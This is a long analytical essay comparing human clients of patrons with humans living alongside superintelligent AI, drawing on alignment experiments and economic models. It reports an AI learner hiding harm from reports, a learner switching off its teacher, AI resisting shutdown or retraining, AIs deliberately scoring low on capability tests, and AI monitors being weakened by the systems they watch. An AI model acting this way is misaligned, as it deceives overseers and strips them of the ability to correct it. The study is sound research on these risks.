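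All 486 episodes were short, with at most two actions each, and they came from three networks that each faced the same 162 starting situations. Without the veto, a learner that simply took the highest reward did avoidable harm in 144 of the 162 situations. Its average reward was also about three times as high, at 68.67 compared with 22.73 with the veto, so anyone who judged the two systems by reward alone would have picked the harmful one.

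The guarantees require the learner to have a correct model of its world, and people to supply the list of harms and a complete description of the situations that matter. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, or limited the supply, the old judgments allowed some unsafe actions. An earlier test failed overall against criteria Balogh had fixed in advance. Two of the criteria turned out to be badly designed, but one run in five also caused a good deal of avoidable harm. Balogh raised the learner's reward but did not create the situation Hinton worries about, in which the learner is more capable than its teacher. Nobody has yet tried the method on a large language model.

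Another trial gave the learner a way to hide what had happened. A version that had learned from reports of harm hid on nearly every step. The reports recorded no harm, while real harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. A version that judged by the person's actual condition caused only unavoidable harm. The difference resembles that between a patron who wants a good name and one who wants his tenants fed. But Balogh concedes that the second version would also fail if a learner could fake the person's relief.

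### Whether trained values carry over

Hinton's advice about training data fits one of Balogh's results. When a source that labels everything harmless has three-eighths of the weight in the learner's training, the measure starts to accept unanswered requests, and at half it starts to accept poisoning. But leaving out bad examples may not be enough. Balogh cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2026) in which one language model picked up another's traits by training on its outputs, even when these were only number sequences. This happened when the two models shared a base or behaved alike. A teacher model might therefore pass on its care or its flaws without anyone seeing them in the data.

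Evidence from large models is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated the models' own misbehavior in a test that used fictional dilemmas and was quite different from the training. Training on examples that closely resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve behavior in separate audits. Learning why some conduct is good seems to help a model behave well, which supports Hinton's view that it should learn this early.

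The audits are less encouraging, because they suggest that a model can learn to pass a test without behaving better elsewhere. Hinton's proposal requires an AI to keep caring for people in a very unfamiliar situation, where it no longer depends on them and they cannot correct it. No test on current models can reproduce that situation.

### Would a caring AI keep its care?

Hinton thinks an AI with a maternal instinct would choose to keep it. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that most such AIs would not want to lose the instinct "because they don't want us to die." This reasoning is sound, though limited. A mother would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to her child, because she cares now about what might happen to the child if she took it.

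However, some people try to escape their sympathy, as Manolo Tinio partly did when he stopped lending. If an AI's care worked like his discomfort at his tenants' sad faces, the AI could solve its problem by removing the care. The mother refuses the pill because she wants her child to be safe, and feeling better would not make the child safer. Developers would have to produce her kind of motive, but it might look the same as Tinio's in training.

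Hinton said "most," and the exceptions could matter. If 100 separate AI systems each had a 99 percent chance of continuing to care for humans, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 37 percent. Copies of one system would probably either all keep caring or all stop, so a failure would be less likely but much worse.

An AI could also lose its care for humans without choosing to, as it learned new things or rewrote parts of itself. Hinton himself questioned in Tenerife whether developers could make a protective disposition last in a system able to change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Balogh's rule deals with accidental loss, but only while the rule and the veto are safe from tampering. Balogh has no general result showing that the learner would choose to keep them.

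One of Balogh's calculations suggests that a learner able to switch off its teacher might sometimes do so. During training, the teacher can interrupt the learner, which reduces the learner's reward. With Balogh's usual settings, the learner gains by switching the teacher off unless its reward from being thanked for helping is at least 82 percent of the reward for its own task. When the reward was 6 for its own task and 3 for thanks, the learner often switched the teacher off. The veto covers harm to the people who ask for water and does not protect the teacher.

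### Caretakers who do too much

Even if a superintelligence looked after people devotedly and permanently, they might gradually lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilization and come to depend on machines to run it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of this in *Human Compatible* (2019) and called it enfeeblement. The writer Brian Christian similarly wrote in a 2025 essay on care that powerful AI might spoil people, as a bad caregiver does, and leave them passive.

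Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks that people could lose both knowledge and the ability to care about things. They learn to care through practice, by noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing themselves without being sure of the result, and making and keeping promises to each other. An AI that writes their messages, chooses the best option and settles every arrangement would leave them few chances to practice. Rousse distinguishes caring for people from catering to them, which means giving them whatever they ask for.

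Rousse gives no measurements, and people have handed many tasks to machines without losing interest in life. But patronage offers some support for the worry. The Pertosa schoolteacher complained that children learned only to look for a recommendation. Enfeeblement would also make abandonment more dangerous. San Ricardo's tenants still knew how to grow rice when the loans stopped, but people who had forgotten how to feed themselves would have much less to fall back on if an AI's care failed.

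Balogh's experiment shows how easily a designer could build in catering by accident. Its list of harms includes every unanswered request, so the learner must always fetch the water, even for someone who could easily pour a glass themselves. A good parent sometimes lets a child struggle to pour their own water. For an AI to do the same, its measure of harm would have to include what people lose when somebody else does everything for them, and designers would find that loss much harder to grade than poisoning.

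Such an AI would also have to refuse some requests. Christian notes that good caregivers often act against what a person wants in the moment for that person's own good. A mother who does this is not under her baby's control. Hinton wants AI that people can influence and that also truly looks after them, but the more an AI acts on its own judgment of what is good for people, the less say they have. Parents usually resolve this by handing over decisions as the child grows up. People might never catch up with a superintelligence, so it would have to leave them decisions that it could make better itself.

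## Arguments that AI will spare humans out of need or self-interest

Hinton wants AI to care about people because he doubts that anything else would protect them from a superintelligence. Other writers think the AI's self-interest might be enough. A landlord who is short of labor feeds his tenants in a bad year whether or not he likes them, and an AI with no concern for human welfare might likewise spare people who are useful to it.

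The economist Thompson (2025) makes the most hopeful version of this argument in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and places no value on human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson takes away humans' defenses one at a time and works out what the AI would do.

### When stealing doesn't pay

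If a government can take back zinc that an AI steals and punish the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity, the AI does better to buy the zinc. The threat works only if people would carry it out. If punishing the AI would hurt them more than the theft did, they will let the theft go, and an AI that foresees this will steal.

Now suppose the AI is too powerful for any government to punish, but equally powerful AIs rule nearby. People can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. If the AI takes everything they have, it gets 100 this year but only 20 a year afterward, because many of them leave. If it skims 60 a year, nobody leaves. Let *d* be the fraction at which it counts next year's gains compared with today's. Skimming then pays if

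*d* × (100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60,

that is, if *d* is at least 0.5. An AI that values the future less than this takes everything.

Even if a single AI rules everywhere and people cannot flee, it still gains more by taxing them steadily than by taking everything, because people who have just lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a country gains from its prosperity. A superintelligence might be especially patient, since with backups it would have no natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax schedule, because people who trusted it would produce more.

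In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in what people produce later. People can respond by producing only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it has to pay in advance if it wants a large supply. Suppose the delivery would be worth 80 to the AI, while ignoring people and doing something else would bring it 50 now. The AI will pay if it values a later delivery at five-eighths or more of what the same delivery would be worth now. Otherwise it leaves people in poverty. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

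Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But even if people avoid that outcome, the taxing AI leaves them just enough to keep them working, much like the landlord who took everything above 40 baskets. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, though he expects a patient owner to provide food, health care and education where these raise output. Such an owner would have no reason to feed someone who could never work again.

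Even a patient AI will spare people only if they are worth more to it as taxpayers than their land and mines would be without them. In the example, the AI got 60 a year from taxes, but just 20 a year after taking everything. If it could run the mines itself and get 70 a year, stealing would bring it 100 this year and 70 every year after that, so even the most patient AI would steal.

Thompson thinks a superintelligence would still benefit from human labor because of comparative advantage. It might mine zinc better than people do, but computing time spent on mining couldn't be spent designing new machines, so it would gain by leaving the mining to people.

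### Letting AI own property

Thompson considers what a superintelligence would do once it exists, while Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask how the law could prevent conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human capability. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals only partly match the developer's, the developer has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist.

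They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Giving AI systems a right not to be shut down would not reliably solve this. This right benefits the AI only at humans' expense, so the AI would doubt that humans meant to honor it. If humans expected the AI to grow stronger, they would also have a reason to attack it while they still could.

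Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. A buyer and a seller who don't trust each other face a small prisoner's dilemma, which courts solve by enforcing the contract. People might, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since the destroyed side couldn't sue. But if both sides expect to gain from many ordinary trades, they would lose those gains by going to war. The threat of a fine can also influence an AI that owns property.

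Peace lasts while future dealings are worth more than what one side could gain by ending them, much as a patron pays for relief to keep a client's service. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than many people assume. But they exclude AI that could reliably overpower humanity. Such AI "may simply not need anything from humans."

### Better than fighting but worse than before

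*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes what humans had before AI from what they would have if they failed to reach an agreement with it. Bargaining guarantees them only the second, which may be much less. Sardinian shepherds were in a similar position after they lost the common pasture. They could gain by accepting a landowner's terms and still be worse off than when the pasture was open to everyone.

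In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, and their welfare is

1 − *e*^(−*s* × *x*),

where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for them, they reach the same welfare with a share of 0.1.

The AI uses the rest for its own goal. Its output is its capability, *κ*, times its share of the resources. If humans get too little to sustain their labor and institutions, the AI produces only a fraction *θ* of this. Mohseni calls *θ* the AI's independence. At 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at 1 it does not need them at all. Finally, the AI's payoff is

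(1 − *α*) × goal output + *α* × human welfare,

where *α* is its alignment, or how much it cares about people.

Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about people, so *α* is 0. It produces *κ* × (1 − *x*) with their cooperation, and would produce *κ* × *θ* if it kept everything and did without them. It therefore gains from cooperating only if the humans' share, *x*, is less than 1 − *θ*. Humans need a share of 0.1 to be as well off as before, so exchange alone can keep them that well off only if the AI's independence, *θ*, is below 0.9. This assumes that sustaining human labor takes no more than 0.1. Capability, *κ*, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a superintelligence that still needed people could give them a large share and still gain, while a much weaker AI that didn't need them would have no reason to do so.

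Under the same condition, comparative advantage may not be enough. Suppose human work adds 3 percent to the most the AI could produce alone, so *θ* is about 0.97. People still have a comparative advantage in something, and the AI would gain by employing them for a share of less than 0.03. But it would lose by paying them the 0.1 they need to be as well off as before.

An AI that needs people badly may still give them little. Suppose it takes a share of 0.05 to keep people working, they would lose half their earlier welfare if negotiations failed, and the AI has all the bargaining power. The AI gives them 0.05, which leaves them with a welfare of about 0.39, 62 percent of what they had before AI. Popkin thought patrons behaved this way. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62 percent of them, some division could have left both sides better off without any care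 for humans, but humans ended up better off in only 37 percent. The difference was due to the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

In this model, as in Thompson's second case, competition between AIs helps people by raising what they receive. But no AI will offer them more than 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is its independence, so rivals with an independence of 0.95 would stop bidding at 0.05. If several groups of people compete to supply what an AI needs, the AI can play them off against each other until each group gets only what it would have without a deal, as landlords could when families were waiting for a plot.

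People could also threaten to damage the AI's output if it refuses them. Once the AI is fully independent, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its potential output to bargain for their share of 0.1. If the damage they can do stays the same while the AI grows, this threat weakens. Damage of 2 units is a fifth of the output of an AI with a capability of 10, but only a fiftieth at a capability of 100.

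### How much care would have to replace need

When the AI no longer needs people and has nothing to fear from them, any resources it leaves them reduce its own output. It will leave them a share of 0.1 only if it cares enough about their welfare to make up for the lost output. With a capability of 10, leaving that share reduces its output by 1 unit and gives humans a welfare of 0.63. The AI therefore gains only if *α* × 0.63 is more than (1 − *α*) × 1, where *α* is its alignment, which means *α* has to be above 0.61.

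| AI capability | Minimum alignment if resources stay 10 times as productive for humans | Minimum alignment if their productivity matches AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

These are lower limits. If the AI had all the bargaining power, it would need an alignment of about 0.73 in the first row.

The numbers also depend on the units. If we measured the AI's output in units ten times as large, the capability of 100 would become 10 and the 0.94 would become 0.61, although the AI had not changed. The 0.94 therefore does not mean that 94 percent of an AI's values must be right. The trend in the middle column holds in any units, but only for AIs with what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more resources, and it can do more with them as its capability grows. For an AI whose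 goals could be fully met, the required alignment would stop rising.

### Whether a caring AI would be replaced

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the long-run outcome depends on which versions spread. Mohseni supposes that versions grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring version that leaves people a tenth of the resources would then grow more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, just as the landlord who gave relief added to his estate more slowly than his stingy neighbor.

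Sanctions can reverse this. For example, a developer could retire an uncaring version, or customers could leave it. If monitors catch half of the uncaring versions and take half of what those versions have, the expected penalty is 0.25, which is more than the 0.1 they save, so they die out. If monitors catch only one in ten, the penalty falls to 0.05 and the uncaring versions take over.

If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, uncaring versions weaken the monitoring as they spread. With the numbers above, the uncaring versions still die out if they start at less than 60 percent of the population, but take over if they start above that. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

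A single devoted AI might not be enough either. Each AI that cares about people benefits when another one pays to support them, so each would rather let the others pay. Popkin thought villagers treated common insurance much the same way. The AIs that do pay grow more slowly, and in the model, if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually shrinks until people are no better off than before AI.

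This result depends on the assumption that versions spread by keeping resources for themselves. Developers now choose which models to copy, and they could choose those that treat people well. Mohseni counts this as a sanction but concedes that it is closer to animal breeding than to natural selection. The sanction would presumably weaken if AI systems started making those choices.

### Promises made while people can still say no

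A stronger AI might want to promise people good terms, but people would have little reason to believe the promise. Mohseni considers two periods. After the first, humans can keep their current terms by stopping the AI from becoming more capable and independent. They do this if they expect worse terms later, even if letting the AI develop further could have made both sides better off.

In one example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 between the periods. Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power, and found that humans made this kind of wasteful stop in 65 percent of cases if the AI did not care about them. The figure rose to 86 percent at an alignment of 0.8, because a moderately caring AI already gave people a good deal that they didn't want to risk. It fell to 43 percent at 0.99, and reached zero only when alignment passed about 0.995.

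They would also disappear if the AI could commit in the first period to a share it would give later. Mohseni recommends developing ways to do this while humans can still refuse to continue. A promise made later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, as Manolo Tinio's written contracts reflected his. But even an early promise would have to bind an AI that might come to outthink whoever enforced the promise, and nobody yet knows how to make one that would.

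People would also need to know when to stop. If they will stop any AI they know to be highly capable, a highly capable AI gains by doing badly on their tests, whether or not it cares about people. Hiding its ability is then no sign of bad intentions, and a low test score is weak evidence of what an AI can do. This holds in the model as long as hiding takes little effort and is unlikely to be detected, and highly capable AIs are not too common. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to stop on capability alone.

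To maintain their leverage over AI, people should also measure how much it still depends on them for labor, chips and electricity, and keep the ability to harm its interests. Restricting access to computing could preserve some leverage, but whoever controls the chips and data centers would hold it, and they might not share the benefits.

### Would humans be cheap to keep?

One objection is that AI could make the economy so productive that people would need only a tiny fraction of it. The last column of the table partly supports this. If human productivity rises as fast as AI capability, people need only 0.001 of the economy when capability reaches 1,000, and the minimum alignment stays at 0.61.

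It doesn't fall below that, because the AI can also do more with whatever it gives up. A thousandth of the resources is worth as much to an AI with a capability of 1,000 as a tenth is to one with a capability of 10. An AI that didn't care about humans at all would still gain by taking that last thousandth. Mohseni also doubts that human needs can keep shrinking, since people need some land, food and energy however good the technology gets.

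The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* bases the same hope on a small amount of care. It argues that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to mistreat them the way farmers mistreat animals to get cheap meat, and that looking after them would take very little of its resources. Its author expects AI trained on human writing to care at least a little, just as people would probably not let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were cheap and safe. The author grants in the comments that the argument fails without this care.

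A commenter objected that a superintelligence might not spare humans even if doing so took very little of its resources. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, leaving enough light for Earth would use about as small a share of its resources as a few dollars are of a billionaire's wealth, but billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who would like them. The author replied that philanthropy exists, and that humanity as a whole is harder to overlook than any one person. This reply is reasonable, but it might not help anyone alive today, because the author concedes that a stingy enough superintelligence could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

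### Would AI simply leave people alone?

An AI that doesn't need people may also have little reason to harm them. In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, getting rid of them becomes easier but also less worthwhile. Barnett compares such people to hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's plans.

Builders destroy the habitats of wild animals that never got in their way either, simply because they want the land. Barnett gives three reasons why people might do better than wild animals:

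- People can negotiate, trade and keep agreements.
- AI systems may protect weaker parties because newer systems will one day outclass them too.
- People may be able to enhance their own abilities.

Steven Byrnes, another participant, doubts that negotiation would help much. An AI that could profit from a pandemic might offer not to start one for a large payment. Both sides would prefer this deal to the pandemic, but the AI could later demand more. As people had less to offer and could do less damage, the terms would worsen, until the AI offered them only a painless death. Byrnes also doubts that AI systems would respect a norm of protecting the weak. Most people want to follow the norms around them, but an AI without that motive would follow them only if someone powerful enough enforced them.

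Barnett answered that even extortion would probably leave people better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth, though he admitted he had not fully defended this. Mohseni's model conflicts with this claim, because nothing in the bargain guarantees people what they had before. Mohseni accepts that they would keep it if the AI took nothing of theirs. But the AI could make them poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. The comparison with hunter-gatherers also supports this worry, since many of them lost their land to farmers and ranchers who had nothing against them.

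Barnett's argument works best for people who want only a comfortable life. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care enough to let them. Mohseni finds that the more effective the correction is, the more the AI has to care, because an AI with goals of its own has more to lose by accepting it.

### Unequal partners in nature

Very unequal partners sometimes stay together in nature. Salib and Goldstein mention small cleaner fish that can safely enter a predator's mouth to eat debris from its teeth. The predator spares them because it wants its teeth cleaned, so the example shows that protection can exist without affection, but not that it can exist without need.

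Mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Mohseni points out that most of their genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, which put the host in control, and that the host still needs its mitochondria. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired a chemical pathway that made its mitochondrion unnecessary, and then lost the mitochondrion.

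Horses and mules did much of the hauling and plowing in the United States until tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and most of their population then disappeared. Many of today's horses probably exist because people enjoy keeping them, but people decide how many horses there are, which ones breed and how they live. If humans survived alongside AI on those terms, AI would make these decisions for them.

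### Where Thompson and Mohseni part

In their models, Thompson and Mohseni both expect that if an AI needs people, it will leave them enough to keep producing. They judge this outcome differently because Thompson compares it with losing everything, while Mohseni compares it with life before AI.

Thompson and Mohseni disagree mainly about whether AI will keep needing humans. Thompson assumes, without proving it, that human output stays valuable to a superintelligence because of comparative advantage. Mohseni assumes, also without proof, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. But Mohseni accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on humans need not end. It would end if AI could do all human work, or if robots could build and supply data centers without human help.

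Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He argues that it would have little reason to steal but might still harm people through pollution, and that they could pay it to stop. But they would need something it wanted. If that was their land, each payment would leave them with less to offer next time.

The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, sees a similar weakness in comparative advantage, although he thinks it could keep people in well-paid jobs. Comparative advantage protects people because the supply of AI is limited. If the energy that sustains them could run more AI instead, it might be more profitable to starve them and build more AI. Their protection would then depend on whether a person's work is worth more to the AI than the food, land and power the person uses.

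The history of patrons who stopped needing labor favors Mohseni's assumption, though the mechanical cotton picker replaced only one kind of work and people could still look for others. A more direct test would measure how long chip factories, power plants and data centers could keep running if people stopped coming to work.

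## How far the experience of clients applies to humans living with AI

The history of patrons suggests a gloomy forecast for people who live alongside advanced AI:

1. Patrons tend to abandon their clients once they no longer need them, have no punishment to fear from them and face no rival patron.
2. Advanced AI, or the few people who control it, may come to stand in that position toward most of humanity.
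3. Unless something else supports them, most people should therefore expect abandonment.

Nobody seems to have published this argument from the research on clientelism, though several writers on AI make parts of it with other examples.

### Do patrons usually abandon clients they don't need?

The first premise fits San Ricardo, the cotton plantations of the American South and the sugar estates of northeast Brazil, though the cause is less certain in Brazil. But researchers often studied these places because relations had broken down. A landlord who kept lending rice to tenants he could easily replace would have caused no strikes and few newspaper reports. The cases show that many patrons stopped helping, but not what share of all patrons did.

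The restraints on patrons also tended to weaken together. In Central Luzon, tenants became easier to replace while landlords gained police support and offered increasingly similar terms. A landlord freed from only one of these restraints might have kept lending to tenants.

Abandoned clients could often find other work because the wider economy still needed their labor. Cotton pickers took city jobs, and evicted sugar workers came back to cut cane by the day. If AI could do every kind of work, people would have no other employer to turn to, so abandonment would do them far more harm. On the other hand, the owners of such AI could not tell themselves, as a planter could, that the people they abandoned would find work elsewhere.

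### When the patrons are people

The people, companies and governments that control AI are the closest match to the old patrons. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without people. People influence these institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy, and also just by taking part. A government that depends on income tax has to keep its workers healthy enough to earn, whatever its leaders think of them.

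If AI takes over the work, this second kind of influence disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the first to weaken with it. This can happen without any AI seizing power. Leaders who keep people involved for those people's sake lose out to competitors who don't. Companies that have replaced their workers can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

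David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who coauthored the paper, summed up the idea in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks liberal democracy spread because countries that educated and freed their citizens had stronger armies and economies. Precolonial chiefs in Southeast Asia competed for followers for much the same reason.

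Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger the "intelligence curse," after the resource curse, the idea that natural wealth can leave a country's people worse off. A company buys laptops for its analysts because a laptop is no use without an analyst, but it would buy AI to replace them. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies earns nothing by educating children who will never have jobs. Drago suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5 percent in the United States. If those shares rose toward the share that oil states get from oil, governments would have much less financial reason to look after workers.

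A fall in workers' share of national income would be a poorer warning sign, because their leverage depends on whether anyone would miss their work. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that technology that reduced workers' share would raise wages in all twelve industrialized economies it examined. Workers can earn more from a smaller share if total income grows enough.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that governments may lose interest in most citizens but doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI earns no wages, all the income goes to its human owners. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and companies could also ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree to change course. The notes estimate that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its operators want, is about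 a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) also explores an unlikely but severe outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Most people would then be clients of a small group of other people.

### What oil states do for their people

Rulers who live off oil have little financial need of their subjects, so they offer a partial test of the second premise. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, and each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money.

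*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) explains the difference by what the rulers feared. It argues that rulers with oil keep the money by default, because schools and clinics bring them little revenue and educated citizens may challenge them. They become generous when an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government and they think welfare will draw away its supporters. In Oman, left-wing rebels in the south were fighting the sultan when his son Qaboos deposed him in 1970. The father had spent little on his people, and Qaboos expanded public services quickly, the reverse of what happened with the Tinios at San Ricardo. The paper attributes this expansion more to the rebellion than to Qaboos's character.

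They tested the idea on countries around the world. In the fifteen years after such a threat began, oil-rich countries had secondary school enrollment about 15 percentage points higher than oil-rich countries without one. Inequality in health care and education also fell, though the results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, presumably because better services don't satisfy people who want their own state. Threats in countries without oil, where rulers had less money to give away, had no such effect either.

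A rich ruler may pay for welfare more readily than a poor one because he has more to lose. Suppose he receives 1,000 this year and has a one-in-five chance of losing it to a revolt. Welfare costing 50 would cut that chance to one in ten, saving him 100 on average. A ruler who receives only 200 would save 20 on average for the same 50, so he does better to refuse.

AI could change this calculation by making force more reliable. Eibl and Hertog count desertion by soldiers among the main risks of repression. Suppose machines that never desert would cost the richer ruler 20 and cut the chance of revolt to one in a hundred. Once he bought them, welfare could save him at most another 10, so he would no longer pay 50 for it. If he received 10,000, though, removing the remaining chance of revolt would be worth 100, and he might pay for welfare after all. A ruler's enormous wealth could therefore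 protect people as long as they pose even a slight threat.

The Gulf states also suggest that being useful doesn't guarantee a ruler's protection. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, but citizens get most of the benefits. The state needs foreign labor, but it can replace any particular worker and deport one who protests, while it can't get rid of citizens as easily.

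*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses oil states to argue for taxing AI. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which seems inconsistent with Eibl and Hertog's figures for Oman. The paper is more persuasive when it argues that governments should pass such a tax while they still have a reason to care about citizens. But the tax wouldn't itself give a government a reason to spend the revenue on the unemployed, so the law would also have to specify who gets it.

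### Whether democracy comes first

The evidence that oil keeps bad governments in power seems clearer than the evidence that it ruins good ones. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) finds strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico successfully moved to democracy. A minority of researchers think this pattern is a statistical illusion. Ross answers that companies explore less in badly governed countries, which should make those countries look poorer in oil, not richer.

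Oil's effect on democracy depends on conditions that scholars still dispute. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, put the profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

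Norway is the most encouraging example for rich democracies that may soon depend on income from AI, because their citizens, like Norway's, already have votes, courts and pensions. Eibl and Hertog also expect welfare programs to last once they exist, since cutting them gives opponents a cause to organize around. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Oil revenue supplemented these contributions but never replaced them, so Norway cannot show whether a democracy would survive if its citizens had nothing to contribute.

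The online essay *The benevolence of the butcher* imagines 10,000 people who own all the AI and robots and trade only with each other. Striking would give everyone else no leverage, because nobody would want their labor, and if they revolted, the robots would shoot without hesitation. One commenter answers that voters would keep their formal power even if their work were worthless. The owners depend on formal power too, since most of what they have is legal title, which police and courts enforce. If machines reliably follow the proper chain of command, an elected government could control its army more firmly than it does now.

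The essay replies that institutions might survive for a while out of habit, until the powerful noticed what they could get away with. Central Luzon offers some support for this. Tenants there had a tenancy law and elected Socialist mayors, but landlords could still call on the constabulary. A vote protects people only if it controls whoever uses force. The essay therefore considers giving each citizen part of a cryptographic key needed to command the AI. It would be hard to let large groups refuse an order without letting one person paralyze the country, and citizens of other countries would still have no veto.

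Proposals for sharing the wealth from AI face a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research organization, points out that they differ mainly in how much control citizens would get over the capital, as well as the income from it. If a monthly payment falls short, people have to ask politicians for more. Owning part of the capital is closer to having one of the Brazilian cisterns, which kept collecting water whoever was mayor. Unlike a cistern beside the house, though, a share in a data center is worth something only if the people who run it honor the claim.

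Weak leverage can also backfire. Duvenaud expects that if 30 or 40 percent of people lost their jobs, many would have time to protest all day, and even democratic governments would restrict protests to keep functioning. Landlords in Nueva Ecija responded to organized tenants by evicting them. Pressure protects people when meeting their demands is easier than silencing them, and AI could make silencing easier.

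### When AI itself is the patron

People already form lasting ties with AI companions, but these programs do not hold the power in the relationship. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) describes an arrangement with three positions but only two agents. The user talks to the companion, while the company that provides it decides from outside how it will behave. The provider can change the companion's character while the user still sees it as the same companion. In contrast, patients know that a new relationship is beginning when their doctor retires, and San Ricardo's tenants knew when they were dealing with a different Tinio.

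*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) uses Emerson's theory of power and dependence, the source of Blau's account of patrons, to explain how relationships with AI can trap people. A user may come to rely on an AI that remembers years of commitments and preferences. If those records cannot move to another provider, a user who switches has to start again as a stranger, like a tenant who leaves the one landlord who knows his family. For now, the patron is the company that provides the AI. A superintelligence that acted on its own judgment could become the patron itself, though it would differ from a landlord in several ways.

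The most hopeful difference between AI and a human patron is that people help to form the AI's motives, which clients could not do with their patrons. Developers can train AI to care about people, although nobody yet knows whether that care would last in a system they could no longer correct. Developers are also a small group with their own interests, so an AI could be devoted to them and indifferent to everyone else.

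An AI running as millions of copies could also know and look after far more people than a landlord, whose affection seldom reached a whole estate. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that AI can be more impartial and consistent than human leaders, though this can make it less adaptable when a case calls for special treatment. That consistency would have protected a quarrelsome tenant better than affection. An AI also need not die and leave its clients to an heir. But if its copies shared a flaw, people could not escape it by switching to another copy, as a tenant might have moved to a kinder landlord nearby.

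Landlords shared a village and church with the people who depended on them, so a landlord's wife heard the gossip, and neighbors could shame a man who neglected his godson. An AI has no such neighbors, and its reputation among other AI systems would restrain it only if those systems cared how it treated humans. It does learn from human writing, which contains most of what people have said about what the strong owe the weak. But General Tinio presumably knew those duties too, and it is unclear whether knowing them gives an AI a reason to act on them.

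The last difference casts doubt on the whole comparison. Scott reasoned that a man who could get everything he wanted by force would not need clients. A superintelligence might be in that position, and then it would not be a patron. The evidence about patrons concerns people whose power had limits, and much of their generosity came from those limits. So did some of their cruelty, as when landlords pressed tenants hard because they wanted the rice. The record therefore gives little reason to expect either generosity or cruelty from a superintelligence without those limits.

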